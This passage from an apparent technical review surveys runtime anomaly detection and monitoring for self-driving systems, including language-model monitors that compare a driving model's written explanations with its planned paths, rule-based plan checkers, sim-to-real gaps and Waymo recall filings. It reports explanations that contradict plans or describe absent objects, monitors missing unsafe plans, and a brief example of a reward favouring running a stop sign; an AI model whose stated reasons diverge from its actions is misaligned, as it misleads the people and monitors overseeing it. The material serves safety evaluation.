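The detector's lead over older methods depends on the test. With clean sensors, its F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies a detector catches and the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.82, against 0.69 for an isolation forest. When Bastola and colleagues randomly set many lidar readings to zero, the detector's score rose to 0.88 and the isolation forest's to 0.87. They suggest that noise can sharpen the contrast between normal and anomalous driving. Developers have reason to be wary of this explanation, since a detector that improves when its sensors fail may be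 using a peculiarity of the test.

### Comparing a model's stated reasons with its plan

Some recent driving models produce a short written explanation with each plan, such as "change lane to the left because the vehicle ahead is slow". Yu and colleagues checked whether the planned path matches the explanation. They studied Alpamayo 1.5, an open NVIDIA model that plans 6.4 seconds ahead, and collected 150 pairs of explanations and paths in AlpaSim. A closely related model, Alpamayo-R1, was further trained with reinforcement learning (RL), partly to make its plans match its explanations. These models are therefore the closest to RL-trained controllers among the systems covered here that plan a complete path.

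A plan can be checked against its explanation only if the explanation is correct. Human annotators accepted 100 of the 150 explanations. Most of the other 50 described something that was not there, such as a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. Of the 100 accepted explanations, 26 did not match the plan that came with them.

The monitor gives a language model the explanation and the planned path, and the model scores their agreement from 1 (contradiction) to 5 (clear agreement). A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. When the path was given only as raw coordinates, the language models often mistook an ordinary curve for a swerve. In one case, a plan to nudge left around a rubbish bin ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's initial heading because the road bent right. The car had moved from 0.96 metres right of the lane centre to 0.54 metres left of it, as described in the explanation.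 After Yu and colleagues added the distance from the lane centre, the F1 score rose from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82, depending on the language model.

Of the 26 plans that contradicted their explanation, 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 consistent plans. The best version of the monitor, which used Claude Opus 5.5, raised an alarm for 7 of the 9 unsafe plans and 18 of the 91 safe ones. SelfOracle caught at most 3 of the 9 unsafe plans, with a similar number of false alarms. On the separate set of 15 unsafe plans, the monitor with lane information caught 7 to 10.

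However, eight of the 17 unsafe plans in the 150 pairs came with an unreliable explanation. The test of the monitor left these out because a human had already rejected the explanation, but a car has no one on board to do this. If its explanation describes an empty lane where a cyclist is riding, a plan to drive through that lane agrees with the explanation, and the monitor raises no alarm.

The monitor is also slow. Alpamayo makes a new plan ten times a second. With lane information, one language model typically took 3.75 seconds to judge a plan, and another took about 30 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 52 metres in 3.75 seconds. A specialised model that outputs only probabilities needed 0.1 seconds but raised false alarms for 38 of the 91 safe plans. Yu and colleagues did not time the version with Opus 5.5. They ran every monitor on recorded plans, so no alarm changed how the car drove.

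### Whether alarms improve driving

*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that acts on its alarms while the car drives. It adds a checker and an emergency planner to a frozen driving policy. The main tests ran a policy called SparseDriveV2 on Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark that pairs ordinary routes with unusual versions of them. Like the other policies in the study, SparseDriveV2 learned from demonstrations of mostly ordinary driving.

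A separate perception system estimates where other objects are. Written rules then score each proposed path for collisions, time to collision, leaving the drivable area, lane keeping and progress. If no proposed path passes, the car brakes cautiously. In the full system, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) instead selects from a menu of manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. A program generates paths for the selected manoeuvre, and the same rules check them. If every path fails, the model receives the reasons and selects again.

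The table adds these parts one at a time. A route can fail because the car collides with something or never reaches the end.

| System | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With rule check and cautious braking | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With corrected information about the scene as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
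| Full system, given true object positions by the simulator | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The rule check alone prevented almost four fifths of the collisions, but the car completed slightly fewer routes because it often stopped with no way to continue. Better information about the scene reduced collisions further and increased route completion by revealing missed pedestrians and removing false detections. The value of a detector with the same rules therefore depends heavily on the sensors and perception that supply its input.

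Recovery manoeuvres raised the success rate by another nine points but nearly tripled the number of collisions, because driving around an obstacle is riskier than waiting behind it. Which version is better depends on whether the car can safely stand still, and a benchmark that rewards finished routes favours the version with recovery manoeuvres. The choice of manoeuvre also matters. When the system picked one at random, the success rate was 73%, about the same as with cautious braking, and there were 0.21 collisions per route.

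When it could only brake cautiously, the system with corrected scene information rejected all the policy's plans and intervened 54 times per kilometre. With recovery manoeuvres, the rate fell to 20 times per kilometre, because a successful manoeuvre removes the cause of the alarm and so prevents it from recurring. Even the lower rate would be unacceptable in a passenger car, although a normal trip presents far fewer problems than Fail2Drive.

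*AutoAgent0* also compares the full system with six other ways of supervising the same policy, on 160 routes. The policy succeeded on 63.8% of routes alone and completed fewer with each of the six. A rule that brakes when the car is too close to something reduced the success rate to 55.6%. The method most similar to the detectors in earlier sections, an uncertainty monitor, reduced it to 46.3%. SparseDriveV2 scores many candidate paths, and the monitor slows the car when no candidate clearly stands out.

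These results partly reflect how the developers of the new system set up its rivals. A rival's correction could replace the original plan only if it scored higher under the same rules. In one encounter with animals on the road, a correct request to brake did not outscore the original plan, so it was rejected. In another encounter, the uncertainty monitor detected a problem, but the warning did not last for the required three consecutive updates, and the car hit a pedestrian. Both cases are useful to a developer because the car crashed even though the detector responded correctly, and a test of detection alone would have counted them as successes.

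The simulator also pauses while the language model runs. A typical request for a recovery manoeuvre took 4.2 seconds, during which a real car at 50 km/h would travel 58 metres. *AutoAgent0* therefore states that its safety gains do not show that the system would protect a car during an equivalent delay on the road. The rule check is much faster, at about 0.08 seconds for a batch of paths, so the drop in collisions from braking alone is more likely to carry over to real driving than the gain in completed routes. But the check first needs a fresh plan and up-to-date perception, which took about 0.4 and 0.3 seconds respectively on the researchers' shared computers.

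### What applies to controllers trained by reinforcement learning

MDX, which measures Mahalanobis distance in the policy's own features, is one of the few detectors designed for deep RL policies. Its early tests, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used Atari games and policies trained with PPO, a common deep RL algorithm. The abnormal inputs were images with random noise, images with small changes calculated to make the policy choose its worst action, and images from other games. A frame from another game is a much cruder change than rain on a camera, so detecting one is little evidence that MDX would work for driving.

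MDX groups states by action, which suits a game controller with a few buttons. For a policy that can choose any steering angle, a developer would first have to divide the angles into ranges. The same study also used the detector during training, where removing flagged observations reduced the damage that corrupted data did to the policy. Such filtering is less necessary when a policy learns by imitating a fixed set of recordings, because a developer can clean the recordings beforehand.

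Other results carry over more easily when the monitor does not depend on how the policy learned. A rule that rejects paths that would hit a pedestrian works for any policy that outputs a path, but many RL controllers output only the next command. The braking policy with four settings does not output a path for the next three seconds, so a developer would have to predict one by running the policy and a model of the car forward in time.

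Monitors trained on failures need new examples of failures for each policy. *AutoAgent0* attributes part of the problem with imitation learning to situations that are rare in the demonstrations. A small error takes the car into an unfamiliar situation, where it makes a larger one. An RL policy makes such errors during training and can learn to recover from them. However, it may fail in familiar situations because the reward favours dangerous behaviour, as in the earlier example of a car that ignores a stop sign to arrive sooner. A probe trained to detect the first kind of failure may miss the second.

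RL training produces plenty of crashes to learn from, but most come from early versions of the policy that drove much worse than the final one. The developer should therefore freeze the final policy and collect failures from it, as SMARLA did on the simulated motorway and Liang and colleagues did in CARLA. For an RL policy, those failures should be collisions and violations. Distance from a human driver's path makes little sense as a label, because the policy was not trained to imitate human driving.

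The tests with complete policies varied roads, weather, traffic and sensor readings, but not how the car responds to its controls. A rule check that relies on the planned path can miss changes in that response. With the hot brakes described earlier, a planned 14-metre stop takes 23 metres, yet the planned path passes every rule. Detecting this problem requires a detector that checks the car's response, such as PEDM.

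## Evidence from vehicles on the road

A detector trained in a simulator learns the simulator's version of normal driving. Real cameras and brakes differ from their simulated copies, so the anomaly score can rise on a vehicle that has no fault. Researchers have measured this mostly on small cars and other robots. Companies with cars on public roads publish much less about their monitors, but their recalls show which situations the cars mishandled.

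### The same laps in a simulator and in a room

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a 1:16-scale electric car on an 11-metre indoor track with a simulated copy of the car and track. Three lane-keeping networks learned to steer by imitating 30 laps of manual driving. Each network had one version trained on simulated images and one on real images, and all six versions drove 50 laps without leaving the track.

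The score measured a network's uncertainty about steering as the variance of the steering angles it produced when it processed the same image many times with random parts of the network switched off. For all three networks, the score was higher on the physical car than in the simulator, although the steering angles had practically the same distribution in both. The increase was negligible for one network, small for another and large for the third. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise and brief changes of light in real images caused the increase.

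By convention, a small difference is about 0.2 standard deviations and a large one about 0.8. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and a threshold set in the simulator flags 1% of normal moments. On the physical car, the same threshold would flag 1.7% if scores rose by the small difference and 6.3% if they rose by the large one. At ten decisions a second, false alarms would rise from 360 an hour to about 600 or 2,300. The physical car also used only 16 passes per image, against 64 in the simulator. Using fewer passes doesn't raise the average variance, but it makes each estimate about twice as noisy, so scores cross a high threshold more often.

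Stocco and colleagues used the simulated scores to choose which laps to repeat in the room, not to stop the physical car. They had corrupted the camera images with 19 effects, such as fog and blur, at five strengths. The car completed its simulated lap in 86 of these conditions, and they selected those with uncertainty above the median. The physical car failed in 25 of the 86 conditions. The selection included 21 of these failures, while a random half would have included 12 or 13. It also included 21 of the 61 conditions in which the physical car drove safely. They report that the method misses just 5% of the severe failures, but they divided the 4 it missed by all 86 conditions. There were only 21 severe failures, so the method missed 19% of them.

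With the corruptions, the car left the track for good in 191 of 285 laps in the room, compared with 152 of 285 in the simulator. Images altered to mislead the network led to failures more often in the simulator (32 of 36 laps) than in the room (22 of 36). A developer who ranks faults by severity in a simulator may therefore get the order wrong.

To find the source of such differences, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested a similar small car in four setups: entirely in simulation, as a real car receiving simulated sensor data, as a real car with virtual obstacles drawn into its real sensor data, and entirely in reality. Differences in perception changed the driving more than differences in how the car responded to commands. This suggests that a detector that uses images will need more adjustment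 than one that compares speed with brake commands. However, a small car in a room puts little strain on its tyres and brakes, so the result may not hold at 50 km/h.

The vehicle's response also becomes a problem in faster manoeuvres. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares a learned controller in simulation with measurements from a test vehicle. The real manoeuvres peaked at 5.6 metres per second, while the simulated ones peaked at 12.8. On a curve with a radius of 10 metres, a car turns at 0.56 radians per second at the lower speed and 1.28 at the higher, so a detector trained on simulated turning rates could flag a good turn. Dividing the turning rate by the speed removes this difference.

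The same comparison exposed a defect in the simulator, whose errors in sideways acceleration and body roll were inconsistent with each other. A network trained on the simulator's data to predict the next state would consistently err in the same direction. Gardille and Ahmad's t-test, which detects that pattern, would report a fault in a healthy car.

### Detectors on other robots

Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026), in *RAPT*, moved a detector from simulation to a physical humanoid robot. RAPT learns from simulated runs how the robot normally moves, then compares its predictions with the robot's measurements 50 times a second. It caught 89% of the anomalies across 78 hardware trials, with fewer false positives than the other detectors that were fast enough. Even if all 78 trials contained an anomaly, the 95% interval for the detection rate would run from 80% to 94%. The result is encouraging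 for detectors that monitor movement, but the robot was tested in a laboratory, without traffic.

*SAFECAST* (2026) reports a much weaker result for robots that follow instructions using camera images. Its detector was trained on simulated runs, and its threshold was set using real recordings. On real runs it had an AUROC of 0.41, which means that failed runs tended to score lower than successful ones. A version trained only on real data did worse, at 0.23. The simulation-trained detector had an F1 score of 0.52, which flagging every run would match if 35% of the runs failed. Resetting the threshold with new data can correct for scores that are too high everywhere, but not for scores that rank the runs in the wrong order.

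Simulation can also mislead developers about which faults need a detector. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) tested 120 disturbances both in simulation and on a physical rover. Of the 61 that made the simulated rover fail, 58 also made the real one fail, a result the paper emphasizes. But the real rover failed on 28 of the 59 disturbances that the simulated one handled, so a pass in simulation correctly predicted a pass on the real rover only slightly more than half the time. The researchers selected the 120 disturbances, so these proportions do not describe ordinary driving.

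### Reinforcement learning in real cars

*Sim2Real-AD* (2026) tests the controllers closest to the kind Gardille and Ahmad had in mind. The researchers trained policies by deep RL in CARLA, with a reward partly based on a vision-language model, and ran one on a full-size car without further training. In a simulated rehearsal, they replaced the policies' top-down view of the scene with a noisier one computed from a single camera. The most successful policy then completed 8 of 30 trips. Another collided in 12 of its 30, and a third ran red lights in 16 of its 30. The paper attributes both the collisions and the red-light violations to the noisier view, and cites them as a reason for adding a safety-monitoring layer to the real car. This is evidence that an RL policy needs outside checks after such a change, but not that novelty detection is the right check.

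Reinforcement learning (RL) can also be a second stage of training, as with NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1. Less public information is available about robotaxis in commercial service. In its recall filings, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, mentions maps, predictions of other road users and priorities among hazards, but not how it trained the software that chooses a manoeuvre. Its record is evidence about a complete automated driving system, not about a pure RL controller.

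### What went wrong in Waymo's cars

A recall in the United States is a legal notice of a safety defect, which the manufacturer files with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. The manufacturer must file one even if it has already repaired every car, as NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains when discussing an earlier fault involving chains and gates.

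The flood recall, which covers 3,791 vehicles, is the clearest case of detection without an adequate response. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April, detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The car needed a rule that made it stop, and a more sensitive detector would not have helped. Waymo's interim remedy used weather rules and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when flooding was likely, without changing the detector or adding a rule to stop.

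The filing's chronology starts with that event, but Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty Waymo was pulled from high water on 4 April. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The first restrictions had apparently not kept every car away from floodwater.

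The construction-zone recall covers 3,871 vehicles, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo says that in the Bay Area events the software either missed the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A novelty detector might help with missed zones, but misplaced priority is a bad decision that can occur even when the car has recognised the scene correctly.

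Waymo stopped freeway driving until it had updated the software, and it made more remote assistance available. The new version also slows the car when it detects a possible construction zone. This resembles the two-threshold design discussed earlier, in which weak evidence triggers a mild response.

Waymo expected its cars to encounter construction zones. When it opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, one of its engineering directors said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, as Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Knowing about this type of situation did not ensure that the cars could handle every version of it.

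The problem came back in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department cited three cars that had entered a construction zone and one that had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets and recalled 4,488 vehicles, but was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall.

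A second recall of the same 4,488 vehicles concerns police hand signals. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash behind it. On 8 May, an officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a collision. In MDP terms, the current view no longer contained all the information the car needed, because it didn't include the earlier order to stop. A detector that scores single views would treat this one as an ordinary clear junction, and a detector with a one-second window would do the same once the officer had been hidden for more than a second.

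A crash report that Waymo sent to NHTSA (2026) probably describes the same event, although the public copy doesn't give the exact day. In the report, a Waymo in Austin collides at 8 mph with a car that an officer had directed into the junction. Waymo marked the vehicle as within its operational design domain (ODD), so a check of the ODD's limits would not have raised an alarm. No one reported an injury. Waymo completed a software update for hand signals on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

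### A familiar bus and a new software release

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the school-bus cases, cars stopped or slowed for a bus, then drove on because their software wrongly determined that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, traces the fault to an August 2025 software release with a new method for predicting what other road users will do. A stopped school bus is a familiar sight, so a novelty detector would have been unlikely to raise an alarm. A separate rule that holds the car in place while the stop arm is out would address the fault directly, provided the car recognises the arm.

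Waymo found the first known event, on 22 September, by monitoring its fleet. Its engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. An Atlanta television station also broadcast a video in September, and the Austin school district documented 19 cases, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Atlanta's schools reported six cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). May is three months before the release that Waymo blames, so the earliest cases may have had another cause.

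Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but the inquiry imposes no restriction by itself.

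Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. If the fleet kept driving 2 million miles a week, as it did in late 2025, it covered about 63 million miles from the start of April to the inquiry. With no citations over that distance, the upper limit on the citation rate, at 95% confidence, is 3 divided by 63 million miles, or about one per 21 million miles. Waymo knows of 12 citations related to the faulty software, which was in wide use for about nine weeks, so the rate then was roughly one per 1.5 million miles. The drop would be an improvement, but the miles since April include a summer holiday with few school buses, and a citation requires someone to notice the car.

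### What fleet data add and lack

For each fault, the table compares the date of the first event described with the date of a restriction or completed update. The hand-signal updates had already begun in mid-September.

| Fault | First event described | Restriction or completed update | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | 20 April 2026 | Limits by weather and map, 20 April | Same day |
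| Construction zones, Phoenix | 11 April 2026 | Freeway limits, 20 April or later | At least 9 days |
| Construction zones, Bay Area | 18 May 2026 | Freeway limits, 19 May | 1 day |
| Closed freeway lanes | 1 October 2026 or later | California's ban, 11 November | Up to 6 weeks |
| Police hand signals | 8 May 2026 | Update complete, 6 November | 6 months |
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | Update complete, 17 November | 8 weeks |

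These times include investigation, repair and, for the freeway ban, a regulator's decision, so they are not detection delays in the earlier sense. They still show the difference in scale between fleet monitoring, which takes days or months, and runtime monitoring, which must work within a few seconds.

Fleet data show how often a fault occurs in real traffic, which no simulator can do. At one citation per 1.5 million miles, a million-mile test would have had about an even chance of producing none. Fleet data also show failures that average safety figures hide. Waymo reports that its cars have 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and NPR notes that independent analyses support the claim that the cars are safer. However, seven of them drove into closed lanes on a single day.

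The cars in those seven events ran the same software in the same region, so the events are not independent evidence. All 13 events in the construction-zone filing fell on three dates. This clustering makes an alarm from the first car to enter a closed lane useful even if it comes too late for that car, because the company can close the road to the rest of its fleet within minutes.

The filings do not record what Waymo's onboard monitors registered. NHTSA's form has a line for any warning that can occur, and that line is blank in the flood, construction-zone and school-bus filings. A monitor may have raised an alarm that the rest of the system did not act on, or there may have been no monitor for that fault, so a recall does not show that a detector failed. If a monitor stops a car safely in front of a closed lane, that stop need not appear in a recall either, so nobody can calculate a detection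 rate or a false-alarm rate from the filings.

Road events also lack a clear starting time. In the hand-signal crash, the anomaly could have begun when the officer took over the junction, when traffic hid the officer, or when the car started to roll. An alarm two seconds before the impact would be late by one definition and early by another. Matched clean runs are also impossible, because nobody can repeat the event without the fault.

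A developer can recover some of this by rebuilding a recorded event in a simulator, hiding the officer at a known moment in one run and leaving the officer in view in a matched run. A tester could go further with the setup of Lambertenghi and colleagues, which draws virtual obstacles into real sensor data. On a closed track, the tester could hide a virtual officer at a chosen moment while a real car drives with its own brakes and cameras, and repeat the test after every software release.
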